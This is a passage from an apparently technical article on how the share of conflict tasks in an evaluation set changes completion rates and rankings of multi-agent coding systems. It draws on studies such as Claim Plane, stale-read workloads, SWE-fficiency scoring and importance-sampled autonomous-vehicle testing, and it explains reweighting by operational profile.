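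The order of the work is another possible explanation. Du and colleagues searched for defects while Relic's runs were under way. If Relic's failures drew their attention to particular tasks, they would have been more likely to find the defects that hurt Relic than those that hurt its competitors. Applying the resulting list to every system wouldn't remove this bias. In the example with systems X and Y, the two systems are equally good. If a tester drops the 240 tasks that X failed, X scores 100% on the remaining 760 in that run and an expected 86% in a rerun, while Y scores 80% on the same tasks.

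The defects may still be real, and the researchers list each one so that others can check it. A more convincing audit would have people who haven't seen any results compare the instructions with the tests for every task. If that is too much work, they could examine an equal number of failures from each system.

The researchers also compared systems that all used Claude Opus 4.6 on 48 sampled pairs, excluding one as broken. Relic completed 28 of the remaining 47, a single agent 26, and two agents without a lead 13. But the researchers didn't apply their exclusions consistently. Ten of the 47 pairs contain a feature that they list as defective or ambiguous, including one whose tests require logging functions that the instructions never mention. Without those ten, Relic's completion rate could be between 49% and 76%, depending on how many of them it completed.

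## How the share of conflict tasks changes the completion rate

Once a tester has decided which tasks and runs count, each stratum has its own completion rate, and the pooled rate lies somewhere between them. With separate trials, the formula from the first section rearranges to

pooled rate = ordinary rate + *w* × (conflict rate − ordinary rate).

The pooled rate therefore changes linearly with the conflict share *w*. For the hypothetical system that completes 30% of conflict tasks and 95% of ordinary ones, each ten-point increase in conflict share lowers the pooled rate by 6.5 points. Another system's rate may fall more slowly or even rise, so the mix also affects the gap between two systems and can reverse their order. An August 2026 study of coding agents shows all of these effects.

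### Thirty pairs of features under four policies

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tests a system of the same name that is designed to prevent conflicts before agents write any code. A planning model first lists the parts of the program each agent will probably need to change. Fixed rules then determine whether two agents may work at the same time.

The test used 30 pairs of features from seven CooperBench feature pools in three Python projects. By the benchmark's labels, 15 pairs were conflicts and 15 were clean, so the conflict share was 50% by design. The clean pairs stand in for ordinary tasks, but they are not a sample of everyday work, because both features in a pair still belong to the same part of a program.

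Each pair ran under four policies:

| Policy | Rule |
|:--|:--|
| Parallel | Both agents work at once, without coordination. |
| Static admission | Each agent reserves everything in its declaration from the start. If the declarations overlap, the agents take turns. |
| Dynamic admission | Each agent reserves only the changes it is expected to make, and can claim others listed as possible when it needs them. An attempt to write anywhere else ends the run. |
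| Always serial | The agents always take turns, in a fixed order. |

DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the 60 declarations once, and both admission policies used them in every run, so differences between the policies can't come from different plans. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. Each pair ran under each policy with three random seeds, for a total of 360 runs.

Nikolaev recorded two outcomes. A run counts as integrated if the two agents' changes combine successfully, even if a feature doesn't do what it should. It counts as a pair pass only if both features also pass their own tests. Pair pass is the completion rate in this study. Each policy had 45 runs on conflict pairs and 45 on clean pairs, with these results:

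| Policy | Conflict pairs: passed | Conflict pairs: integrated | Clean pairs: passed | Clean pairs: integrated |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Parallel | 3 (6.7%) | 15 (33.3%) | 18 (40.0%) | 44 (97.8%) |
| Static admission | 27 (60.0%) | 43 (95.6%) | 18 (40.0%) | 44 (97.8%) |
| Dynamic admission | 15 (33.3%) | 23 (51.1%) | 5 (11.1%) | 19 (42.2%) |
| Always serial | 27 (60.0%) | 43 (95.6%) | 18 (40.0%) | 43 (95.6%) |

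Static admission matched the serial policy because the declarations were so broad that agents ran one at a time in 87 of 90 runs, including 42 of the 45 runs on clean pairs.

Dynamic admission made agents take turns in only six of the clean runs, but the software stopped 46 of the policy's 90 runs because an agent tried to write outside its declaration. In all but one of these, the declaration included the file but not the part the agent tried to change. The stops affected 25 clean runs and 21 conflict runs, so this policy's low completion rates have more to do with incomplete declarations than with conflicts between agents.

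### The same runs at other conflict shares

With a conflict share of 50%, the study's pooled pair-pass rates are 23.3% for parallel work, 50.0% for static admission and 22.2% for dynamic admission. The rates at other shares in the table below were calculated from the published strata, not measured in further runs.

| Conflict share | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Parallel | 40.0% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
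| Static admission | 40.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Dynamic admission | 11.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Lead of static over parallel, in points | 0.0 | 10.7 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 53.3 |

The always-serial policy has the same rates as static admission.

Static admission's lead over parallel work ranges from 0 to 53 percentage points, depending only on the share of conflict tasks. Nikolaev concludes that static admission more than doubled the pair-pass rate, which is correct when conflict tasks make up 50% of the set. At 20%, it would have raised the rate by about a third, and at 100%, it would have multiplied it by nine.

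Since the two policies tie on clean pairs, the lead is 53.3 points times the conflict share. If the study's rates applied to its work, a team whose agents conflict in 5% of pairs could expect to gain about 2.7 points from static admission, but its runs would take longer. Nikolaev estimates an average of 188 seconds per run with static admission and 134 seconds with parallel work. These times are modelled, because the software sent its requests to the language model one at a time under every policy, and they are averages over the 50% conflict mix. But static admission also made nearly all the clean pairs take turns, so most of the delay would probably remain at a low conflict share, even though the gain in completion rate would be small.

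The effect of the task mix also depends on which outcome the tester reports. As the share of conflict tasks rises from 0% to 100%, the share of integrated runs falls from 97.8% to 33.3% for parallel work, but only from 97.8% to 95.6% for static admission. The pair-pass rate for static admission changes by 20 points, so reporting only integration understates the effect of the mix.

### When two systems change places

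At the mix in the study, parallel work and dynamic admission look equally good, with 21 and 20 passes in 90 runs. But 18 of the 21 passes for parallel work were on clean pairs, while 15 of the 20 for dynamic admission were on conflict pairs. Parallel work leads by 28.9 points on clean pairs, and dynamic admission leads by 26.7 points on conflict pairs. The pooled rates are equal when these leads, weighted by their shares, cancel out:

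(1 − *w*) × 28.9 = *w* × 26.7, so *w* = 28.9 / (28.9 + 26.7) ≈ 52%.

Parallel work scores higher below a conflict share of 52%, and dynamic admission scores higher above it. The two policies therefore appear tied only because conflict tasks make up 50% of the mix. At a share of 20%, parallel work has more than twice the completion rate of dynamic admission, and at 80% the reverse is true. A tester could make either policy score higher by changing the share of conflict tasks, even with the same runs.

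The crossing point is only approximate, because the order of parallel work and dynamic admission changed between seeds even at a fixed mix. With the first seed, parallel work passed seven of 30 runs and dynamic admission passed six. The counts were six and seven with the second seed, and eight and seven with the third.

A change in the conflict share can reverse the ranking of two systems only if each is better in one of the strata. Static admission ties with parallel work on clean pairs and beats both alternatives everywhere else, so it would still rank above the other two in any mix that includes some conflict pairs, although the size of its lead would change.

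### Why more conflict can raise a score

Static admission's score rises from 40% to 60% as conflict pairs replace clean ones, although conflict alone would not be expected to raise it. The always-serial runs, which serve as the control, passed 60% of the time on conflict pairs and 40% on clean pairs, so the clean pairs were harder in themselves, at least for this coding model.

Most failures on clean pairs were also unrelated to merging. Under the parallel policy, 44 of the 45 clean runs integrated but only 18 passed, so in at least 26 runs the changes merged successfully and a feature still didn't work.

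Conflict hurts parallel work more than the gap between clean and conflict pairs suggests, because the conflict pairs would otherwise have been easier. The parallel completion rate is 33.3 points lower on conflict pairs than on clean pairs, but 53.3 points lower than the serial rate on the same conflict pairs. Comparing clean and conflict pairs therefore understates the loss by 20 points.

A rising score on a test that becomes more conflict-heavy is weak evidence that a system has improved. If a benchmark's conflict share went from 20% to 80% between two editions, static admission's score would rise from 44% to 56% without any change to the software, while the score for parallel work would fall from 33.3% to 13.3%.

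### How certain the rates are

The arithmetic holds for any rates, but these rates come from a small study. Each policy's 90 runs repeat the same 30 pairs with three seeds, and pairs from the same pool resemble each other, so the precision of the rates depends more on the number of pools, which is seven, than on the number of runs. Nikolaev therefore calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole pools. At the 50% mix, the intervals are 3.3% to 49.5% for parallel work, 25.0% to 78.7% for static admission and 7.1% to 43.9% for dynamic admission.

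The interval for static admission's lead over parallel work is 9.6 to 60.0 points, which is reasonable evidence that taking turns helped on this set but poor evidence of how much it helped. The rates at conflict shares of 0% and 100% call for even more caution, because each is based on only 15 different pairs.

An earlier check shows that a small task set can mislead. In the paper that introduced the system's design, Nikolaev ran six pairs once under each policy. Static admission passed all six and the serial policy passed four, although the agents took turns every time under both. The paper calls the sample too small for comparisons. It also sets out the plan for the larger study, in which both policies passed 45 of 90 runs.

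Only one model wrote code in the larger study, and the software used the benchmark's reference solutions to show each agent which parts of the program to look at first. Most users can't provide that help. Agents that have to find the right code themselves might complete fewer pairs of either kind, and two policies could tie at quite a different conflict share.

### Stale reads in three workloads

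Stale reads are a second example with several agents, and here a lower rate is better. The rates of 1%, 35% and 100% from Khan's study, mentioned in the first section, each come from 100 sessions with GPT-4o. In the "plan-execute" workload (1%), one agent wrote a plan and another then carried it out. In "triage" (35%), three agents handled a support ticket in turn, but one could read the ticket while another was still working on it. In "edit-review" (100%), an editor and a reviewer both read the same document before either wrote to it.

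Khan reports these rates separately for each workload. Pooling them would give 136 of 300 sessions, or 45.3%, because each workload had the same number of sessions. If 80% of sessions were plan-execute and the other two workloads had 10% each, the pooled rate would be 14.3%.

The measured benefit of a remedy varies just as much. When Khan reran the workloads, agents without protection had stale reads in 100% of edit-review sessions, 33% of triage sessions and 0% of plan-execute sessions. With snapshot isolation, a database method that rejects a write if the information behind it has changed, the rates were 0%, 3% and 0%, a benefit of 100, 30 and 0 percentage points.

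These figures are not completion rates. In edit-review, snapshot isolation prevented the stale read by discarding the reviewer's write in every session, so every session would fail a test that required both agents' work to survive. Some stale reads are also harmless. When Khan gave agents the up-to-date value and asked again, the reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, but the editor changed its decision in none of 100.

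The mix has an equally strong effect in a set that nobody designed to cause stale reads. Khan also built six scenarios modelled on published templates for agent software and ran each 100 times. Stale reads occurred in 90 of the 600 sessions, or 15%. All 90 came from the one scenario in which agents shared a workspace that they could all edit. That scenario had a 90% rate and made up one-sixth of the sessions. If only one scenario in twenty were of this kind, the pooled rate would be 4.5%. Khan describes the six as a realistic mix, but the equal number of sessions for each is not evidence of how often developers use each template.

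The number of extra tokens a remedy uses also depends on how often agents conflict. In 155 further sessions with GPT-4o mini, Khan varied the competition for shared items and measured the token overhead of snapshot isolation. The overhead was about 1.08 times the share of attempts that the software rejected. It was about 10% when the software rejected 9% of attempts, and about 100% on the fitted line when the software rejected 93%. Averaging over a conflict-heavy test set would therefore overstate both the overhead and the benefit of the remedy in ordinary use.

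### Scores and rankings in other benchmarks

Scores on single-model benchmarks also depend on the task mix, though they usually change less. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of questions from 54 benchmarks, labeled by subject and required skill. The researchers tested 15 models on sets of 1,000 questions. They drew 100 sets by each of four methods: at random, by subject, and in the proportions of each of two well-known benchmarks.

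Averaged over all models, a model's average accuracy varied by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean between the four methods. These changes are much smaller than the 33 points for parallel work in the Claim Plane calculation. A pooled rate changes by the change in a category's share multiplied by the gap between categories, and the largest possible change in share is from no conflict pairs to only conflict pairs.

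Small changes in accuracy can still change rankings when models score close together. In English, 53.3% of the comparisons between two sampling methods showed a statistically significant change in a model's rank. With 100 simulated sets for each method, even a slight change can be significant, so this percentage is a poor guide to the size of the changes. More informatively, 29.5% of model pairs (31 of 105) had opposite orders on science questions and on questions about art and sports. A different model came first on questions chosen to suit a legal chatbot than on the general set.

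Rankings changed less in a medical benchmark. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined cases from five sources to test whether 12 models could judge how urgently a patient needs care. When they left out one source at a time, individual models' scores changed by up to 13.5 points, but the same models always ranked first and last. Their rank correlations imply that leaving out a source reversed the order of between one and eight of the 66 pairs of models.

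Removing the messages that patients had posted on Reddit caused the largest change in rank. GPT-5-mini fell from third place to eighth, although its accuracy was about 78% with or without them. The Reddit messages were harder than average for the five models that overtook it, so removing them raised those models' scores. A change in the task mix can therefore lower a system's rank by several places without changing its score.

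Linzmayer and colleagues also found that accuracy was highest on cases from HealthBench, an existing medical benchmark. This was partly because three quarters of the clear-cut HealthBench cases were emergencies, which the models recognised most reliably. The researchers state that the pooled accuracy applies to their released mix of cases rather than to the patients a deployed system would handle.

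*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a less stable ranking. It tested eight methods for finding the right agent skill, a package of instructions that an agent can load for a task, among hundreds or thousands of others. A method succeeds if its top three results include the skill that fits the request and exclude a similar skill that conflicts with the request. The conflict here is between a skill and a request, not between two agents.

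The 1,235 requests were of three types, and a different method came first on each:

| Type of request | Requests | RRF | Qwen2.5-7B | BGE reranker |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Requirement from an existing task | 411 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| Particular kind of evidence | 774 | 65.4% | 81.3% | 89.3% |
| Exact form of output | 50 | 0.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |
| All requests | 1,235 | 44.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |

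RRF combines two keyword rankings, while the BGE reranker and Qwen2.5-7B use language models to reorder a list of candidates. The BGE reranker comes first overall because requests for a kind of evidence make up 62.7% of the set. When Ding and colleagues removed those requests, Qwen2.5-7B led with 10.8%, twice the BGE reranker's 5.4%.

Even in a mix of only the two larger types, requirements from existing tasks and requests for evidence, any of three methods can rank first, depending on the proportions. Based on the published rates, RRF leads if requests for evidence make up less than about 4% of the mix, Qwen2.5-7B leads between 4% and 27%, and the BGE reranker leads above that. A small change in the results could move the lower boundary, because RRF leads Qwen2.5-7B by only three requests out of 411 on requirements from existing tasks. The BGE reranker's lead on requests for evidence is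 much larger, but those requests come from only ten groups of related cases.

### Averaging rules as hidden weights

The weight of conflict tasks in the score can differ from their share of the test set, depending on how the tester averages the results. Suppose a tester uses the set from the first section with 100 conflict tasks and 1,900 ordinary ones. If all tasks count equally, the hypothetical system's completion rate is 91.75%. If the tester instead averages the rates for conflict and ordinary tasks, it is (30% + 95%) / 2 = 62.5%, the same as if half of the tasks were conflict tasks.

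Repeated runs can have a similar effect. A tester might run each conflict task ten times, because their results vary more, and each ordinary task once. If the tester then pools all 2,900 runs, conflict tasks supply 34% of them and the completion rate is 72.6%. Averaging each task's runs first would restore the intended share of 5%.

The choice of unit also matters in the skill study. Requests for a kind of evidence come in pairs, with both requests in a pair about the same two skills. Counting each pair once lowers this type's share from 62.7% to 47.0% and the BGE reranker's overall rate from 58.0% to 44.9%, although its search results are the same.

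Some averages give a task more weight the worse a system does on it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined such a rule in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents try to make programs faster. For each task, the benchmark divides the speedup that the agent achieved by the speedup of a reference solution. A ratio *r* of 1 means that the agent matched the reference. The score for *N* tasks is the harmonic mean of these ratios, with a minimum of 0.001 for each:

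score = *N* / (sum of 1 / max(*r*, 0.001) over all tasks).

A task at the minimum adds 1,000 to the sum, as much as 1,000 tasks on which the agent matches the reference. If an agent matched the reference on 497 tasks and fell to the minimum on one, its score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.998.

Real results come close to this extreme. Chen and colleagues calculated each task's share of the sum for eight submitted agents, each using a different language model. The worst ten tasks, 2% of the set, accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum. For the top-ranked agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for 33.6%.

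Raising the minimum from 0.001 to 0.5 limits how much one bad task can count. It changed the rank of six of the eight submissions and reversed the order of eight of the 28 pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from first to third and GPT-5 from second to fifth, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. Chen and colleagues don't propose 0.5 as the correct value, and they consider a heavy penalty for severe slowdowns legitimate. A company that can't tolerate even one very slow run may want that penalty.

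They also compared SWE-fficiency with GSO, a similar benchmark that weights every task equally and scores only whether the agent matches the reference. The two official rankings disagreed on nine of the 28 pairs. Applying GSO's scoring rule to the SWE-fficiency results reduced this to six, so the scoring rule explains part of the disagreement. The different tasks and results presumably explain the rest.

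A harmonic mean could give rare conflict tasks a large influence on the score. Suppose a tester measures how fast agents work together compared with working alone. The agents keep their full speed on ordinary tasks, but waiting for locks reduces it to a tenth on conflict tasks. If 5% of the tasks are conflict tasks, the arithmetic mean is 0.955 but the harmonic mean is 0.69, because conflict tasks contribute about a third of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate it.

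## Estimating completion in ordinary use from a skewed test

A tester who has measured completion rates separately for conflict tasks and ordinary tasks can calculate the overall rate for any mix of the two. To estimate the rate in a particular deployment, the tester also needs to know the mix that occurs there and to have tested enough different tasks of each kind to keep the error small.

### Operational profiles

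An operational profile lists the kinds of tasks users bring to a system and the probability of each. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a systematic way to determine this profile and use it to guide development and testing.

Musa's later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, uses a call-forwarding service as its example. The service's profile gave fax calls 17% of the 500 test cases, or 85. The probabilities in a profile can come from an earlier release, the business plan, field data or, failing those, an estimate. Musa argues that a profile with errors is still far better than none, which is reasonable for fax calls because a phone company counts them anyway. The argument is less reassuring for the share of tasks that involve conflict, because few business plans estimate how often two agents will need the same file.

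*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains why a test that finds many failures may reveal little about reliability. Debug testing looks for failures so that engineers can fix the faults behind them, while acceptance testing checks whether a system is reliable enough for its expected use. In a classic study of nine IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

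A skewed test set is closer to debug testing, but as Zhao points out, a tester can still estimate reliability from it by correcting for the difference between how often each case occurs in the test and how often it occurs in use.

### Reweighting by stratum and by task

The simplest correction takes the rates measured in the two strata and puts the deployment's conflict share into the pooled-rate formula in place of the test's. For the hypothetical system and a deployment with a conflict share of 5%, the estimate is

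0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 95% = 91.75%,

compared with a pooled rate of 62.5% in the half-and-half test set from the first section.

The tester can get the same result by giving each task a weight:

weight = probability of the task in use / probability of the task in the test.

Conflict tasks make up 5% of use and 50% of the test, so each has a weight of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1. Each ordinary task has a weight of 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. The system completed 300 conflict tasks and 950 ordinary ones in that test set. With the weights applied, these count as 30 and 1,805, so the estimated completion rate in use is 1,835 out of 2,000, or 91.75%. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

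Weights for individual tasks become useful when the mix within a stratum also differs from the mix in deployment. Suppose half of the conflict tasks in the test involve edits to a shared file and half involve competition for a lock, so that each kind makes up 25% of the test. The system completes 45% of the shared-file tasks and 15% of the lock tasks, or 30% of the stratum. In deployment, shared-file tasks account for 4% of all tasks and lock tasks for 1%. The weights are therefore 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16 for shared-file tasks and 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04 for lock tasks. With these weights, the completion rate on conflict tasks rises to 39% and the overall estimate to 92.2%.

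To calculate such weights, the tester must know how likely each task was to enter the test. This is easy if a program draws tasks from a pool with fixed probabilities. Nobody can give that probability for scenarios that researchers invented, such as the ten pairs Lyu and colleagues wrote. The tester can only use each one to represent a kind of conflict and count how often that kind occurs in the deployment's logs.

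Very large weights make an estimate unstable. If one kind of task makes up 2% of use but only one of 400 test runs, that run has a weight of 8. The overall estimate changes by two percentage points depending on whether that run succeeds.

### Crash rates from adversarial traffic

Researchers who test self-driving cars have applied this method to simulations with many interacting vehicles. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) starts with a simulated highway that imitates ordinary traffic. Every second, the simulation selects one of 33 manoeuvres for each background vehicle: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. It selects them at the frequencies found in recordings of real drivers.

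In the adversarial version, the software selects the background vehicle that poses the greatest risk at each moment. To measure a vehicle's risk, it multiplies the natural probability of each available manoeuvre by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the car under test, then adds up the products. The vehicle with the highest total then favours dangerous manoeuvres, while all the others drive as usual.

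The software changed only about 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the tested car, but one of the two driving systems crashed in 4.6% of simulated 400-metre drives. In ordinary simulated traffic, that system averaged one crash in 1.54 million miles, or about one in 6 million such drives. The raw crash rate from the adversarial test was therefore almost 300,000 times too high as an estimate for ordinary traffic.

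To correct for the skew, Feng and colleagues multiplied each crash by the weights of every adjusted manoeuvre before it. Suppose drivers in a certain position ordinarily cut in once in 10,000 times, but the test makes them do so half the time. A crash after one such manoeuvre counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. A crash after two counts as 0.0002 × 0.0002, or 0.00000004. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of drives. For all five types of crash, it matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic within the chosen precision.

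The calculation is unbiased only if every manoeuvre that could contribute to a crash in ordinary traffic can also occur in the test. The researchers ensured this by having the selected vehicle follow its natural frequencies part of the time, and they recommend half the time. With half, a manoeuvre is at least half as likely in the test as in ordinary traffic, so no single weight can exceed 2. A tester of software agents could take the same precaution by drawing half of the tasks from ordinary use.

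In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-designed selection rule with a neural network. They trained it on only the moments that mattered for safety, to choose which vehicles should interfere and when. In a basic simulation, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of drives, compared with about one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. As before, weighting brought the two rates into agreement. They also tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30% of its value.

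| Test | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Times fewer |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| 2021, first driving system | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, second driving system | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane highway simulation | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The simulations are stronger evidence than the test tracks, because the 2023 study could check its simulated estimates against 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. That check also showed that one way of training the network produced a test that underestimated the crash rate, even after its results were weighted. The ordinary-traffic figures for the test tracks must be calculations, since nobody could drive a real car through 25 million tests.

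A similar test for software agents could let them work normally and occasionally delay one agent's write until another agent has read the old value. The tester would need to know how often that timing occurs when no one causes it, just as the driving researchers needed recordings of real traffic.

### How many runs of each kind

These savings are possible because crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that an ordinary drive provides almost no information about them. Agents fail at ordinary tasks much more often than cars crash, which limits how much a skewed test can help estimate the overall completion rate.

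Suppose a tester can afford 400 runs, each on a different task, and wants to estimate the hypothetical system's completion rate in a deployment with a conflict share of 5%. The standard error measures the typical size of the error due to chance. For a completion rate *r* measured in *n* independent runs, it is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). For the reweighted overall rate it is

√(0.05² × (standard error on conflict tasks)² + 0.95² × (standard error on ordinary tasks)²).

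The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for four ways of dividing the 400 runs.

| Conflict runs | Ordinary runs | Conflict rate | Ordinary rate | Overall rate |
|--:|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 20 (5%) | 380 | 10.2 | 1.1 | 1.18 |
| 40 (10%) | 360 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 1.15 |
| 80 (20%) | 320 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 |
| 200 (50%) | 200 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.47 |

A test split evenly between conflict and ordinary tasks measures the completion rate on conflict tasks about three times as precisely as a test with the deployment's own proportions. It measures the overall rate less precisely, because ordinary tasks have 95% of the weight in that estimate and the even split includes only 200 runs of them. An evenly split test would need about 620 runs in total to match the proportional test's precision on the overall rate.

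For the overall rate, the best division gives each stratum runs in proportion to its share in use multiplied by √(*r*(1 − *r*)). Here that means

(0.05 × 0.458) / (0.05 × 0.458 + 0.95 × 0.218) ≈ 10% conflict runs.

In this example, raising the share of conflict runs from 5% to 20% hardly changes the standard error of the overall completion rate, but it halves the standard error of the completion rate on conflict tasks. About 20% is therefore a good choice for a tester who wants both rates.

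The best split includes a larger share of conflict runs when ordinary tasks rarely fail. If the system completed 99.9% of ordinary tasks instead of 95%, about 43% of the runs should be conflict runs. An evenly split test would then have a standard error of 0.27 percentage points, half the 0.54 of a proportional test. The tester won't know the true rates in advance, but a small pilot test can provide rough values.

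Zhao recommends accepting a system only if the requirement still holds at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. Suppose a company requires a completion rate of at least 90%. The estimate of 91.75% is above that, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is below 90% with any of the four divisions. The company would need more runs before it could accept the system.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

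Those standard errors assume 400 different tasks. Many testers instead run fewer tasks several times each, with different random seeds. If 200 conflict runs consist of ten runs on each of 20 tasks, and a task always has the same result, the 200 runs contain no more information than one run of each task. The standard error of the conflict rate is then 10.2 points instead of 3.2.

Usually the results of repeated runs are similar but not identical. If *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same task and each task has *m* runs, then

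effective number of runs = number of runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 200 runs give as much information as about 36 independent runs, and the standard error is 7.6 percentage points. Repeats are still useful for measuring how consistently an agent completes a task, but they can't be used to estimate how it handles conflicts that the 20 tasks don't include.

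*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents in 1,280 runs built from only 20 tasks in areas such as scheduling and travel. One model's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the instructions were reworded or interrupted by corrections. Each task contributes five percentage points to these rates, so two tasks becoming impossible could account for the whole drop. The drop would be better evidence about tasks outside the benchmark if it were spread over many of the 20.

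Similar tasks can also have correlated results, even if each runs only once. This is why Nikolaev resampled whole feature pools to calculate intervals for Claim Plane. A tester should likewise group tasks from one project, or variations on one scenario, when calculating standard errors.

### Different users, different rates

Even with precise rates for each stratum, the overall estimate applies only to users with the same mix of work. Zhao therefore argues that a reliability claim must specify the users and their conditions of use. If the hypothetical system keeps the same rate in each stratum everywhere, its overall completion rate will be 94.4% at a company with a conflict share of 1% and 82% at one with a share of 20%.

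Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, illustrated this with single models. Their method, HIP-LLM, combines success rates on different kinds of task according to an operational profile. In their tests, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly in BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but only 55.2% in RACE-H, a set of high-school reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The researchers varied the share of RACE-H questions, and the accuracies imply the following overall rates:

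| Share of RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|--:|--:|--:|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

To a user choosing between these two models, they would look similar under the first mix and very different under the last. The arithmetic is sound, but the 55.2% deserves some caution because it is the lowest of the four models' scores on RACE-H, yet the researchers elsewhere describe a different model as the weakest on that set.

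Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If tasks succeed or fail independently, a completion rate of *p* gives a *p*ⁿ chance of completing *n* tasks in a row. The company with a 1% conflict share has a 56% chance of completing ten tasks in a row, compared with 14% for the company with a 20% share. The researchers exclude agents whose tasks affect each other through memory or tools, because the outcomes of those tasks aren't independent. The *p*ⁿ figures are only rough guides for agents that share resources.

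### When the profile is uncertain

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extended HIP-LLM to systems of several agents. Their framework replaces single values with ranges, including for the operational profile. If a log contains *M* tasks and *m* of them are of a certain kind, the estimated share of that kind ranges from

*m* / (*M* + *s*) to (*m* + *s*) / (*M* + *s*).

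The number *s* sets how much weight prior beliefs about the profile could have. With *s* = 2 and 10 conflict tasks in a log of 200, the conflict share ranges from 5.0% to 5.9%. The hypothetical system's completion rate in use then ranges from 91.1% to 91.8%.

This range is too narrow because it accounts for different prior beliefs but not for sampling error. Another 200 tasks from the same deployment might contain more or fewer conflicts. A standard 95% confidence interval for 10 in 200 runs from about 3% to 9%, which corresponds to completion rates between roughly 89% and 93%. A tester with a short log may therefore gain more from checking more tasks from ordinary use for conflicts than from running more tests.

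The framework also covers how the agents' results are combined. Suppose three agents answer the same question and the system takes a majority vote. For each kind of task, let *F* be the probability that at least two agents fail, and *V* the probability that the voting step itself fails. Then

system failure rate = *V* + (1 − *V*) × *F*.

The system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of task, weighted by the profile. Adding agents can reduce *F*, but the failure rate can never fall below *V*.

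Tunctürk and colleagues applied this to agents that read official web pages about chemicals and list the hazard statements for each substance. They gave nine substances to three models, ten times each. Two substances had a single hazard statement and seven had more. They assumed that 20% of requests in use would concern substances with a single statement and 80% would concern substances with more.

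| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure rate in use |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the agents | – | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The calculated range for the vote can be checked roughly by hand. GPT-5-mini never failed, so two agents fail together only when both of the others do. On substances with several statements, the probability of this is 10.1% × 42.9% ≈ 4.3% if they fail independently. Multiplying by the 80% share gives 3.5%, close to the lower end of the range.

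The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single agents, but it did not clearly outperform GPT-5-mini alone. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the system's failure rate would be 8.3% to 10.8%, about as high as Gemini's. The formula doesn't include the situation that caused the vote's single failure, in which a call to Gemini was lost and the other two agents disagreed about one statement.

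Counting repeated runs on one substance as if they were separate substances makes the ranges look more precise than they are. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance only once, the range became 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the calculated vote. These ranges overlap so much that the test can't show whether voting is better or worse than the best agent.

The researchers also varied the share of single-statement substances from 5% to 35%, which widened the range for the vote from 2.6 to only 3.8 percentage points. The profile mattered less in this case than the small number of tests. In the hypothetical conflict test, where the two rates are 65 points apart, the same 30-point change in share would move the overall rate by 19.5 points.

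The three agents in this case read saved pages and had nothing to overwrite or lock, so the case doesn't test conflict. A tester also can't predict conflicts from how often each agent fails alone, because two agents that never fail alone can still ruin each other's work. The tester should measure the completion rate on conflict tasks with all the agents running, and use the profile only to combine that rate with the rate on ordinary tasks.

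### When reweighting fails

Reweighting corrects how often each kind of task appears in a test, but it can't make a task resemble the work in a deployment.

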